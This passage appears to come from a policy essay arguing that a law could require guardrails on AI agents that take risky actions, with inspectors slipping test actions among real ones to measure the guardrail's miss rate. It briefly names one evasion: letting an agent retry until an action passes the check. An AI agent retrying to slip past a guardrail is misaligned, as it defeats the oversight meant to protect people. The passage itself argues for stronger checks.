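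A government could also require a guardrail on agents that take risky actions. Every company that runs such agents would then have to buy or build one. If the law required only some form of check, most companies would choose the cheapest filter. A better rule would limit the share of harmful actions a guardrail can miss, measured with test actions that an inspector slips in among the real ones. LawZero would then gain customers if its probabilities were better than its rivals', and a company that let its agent retry until something passed would fail the inspection.
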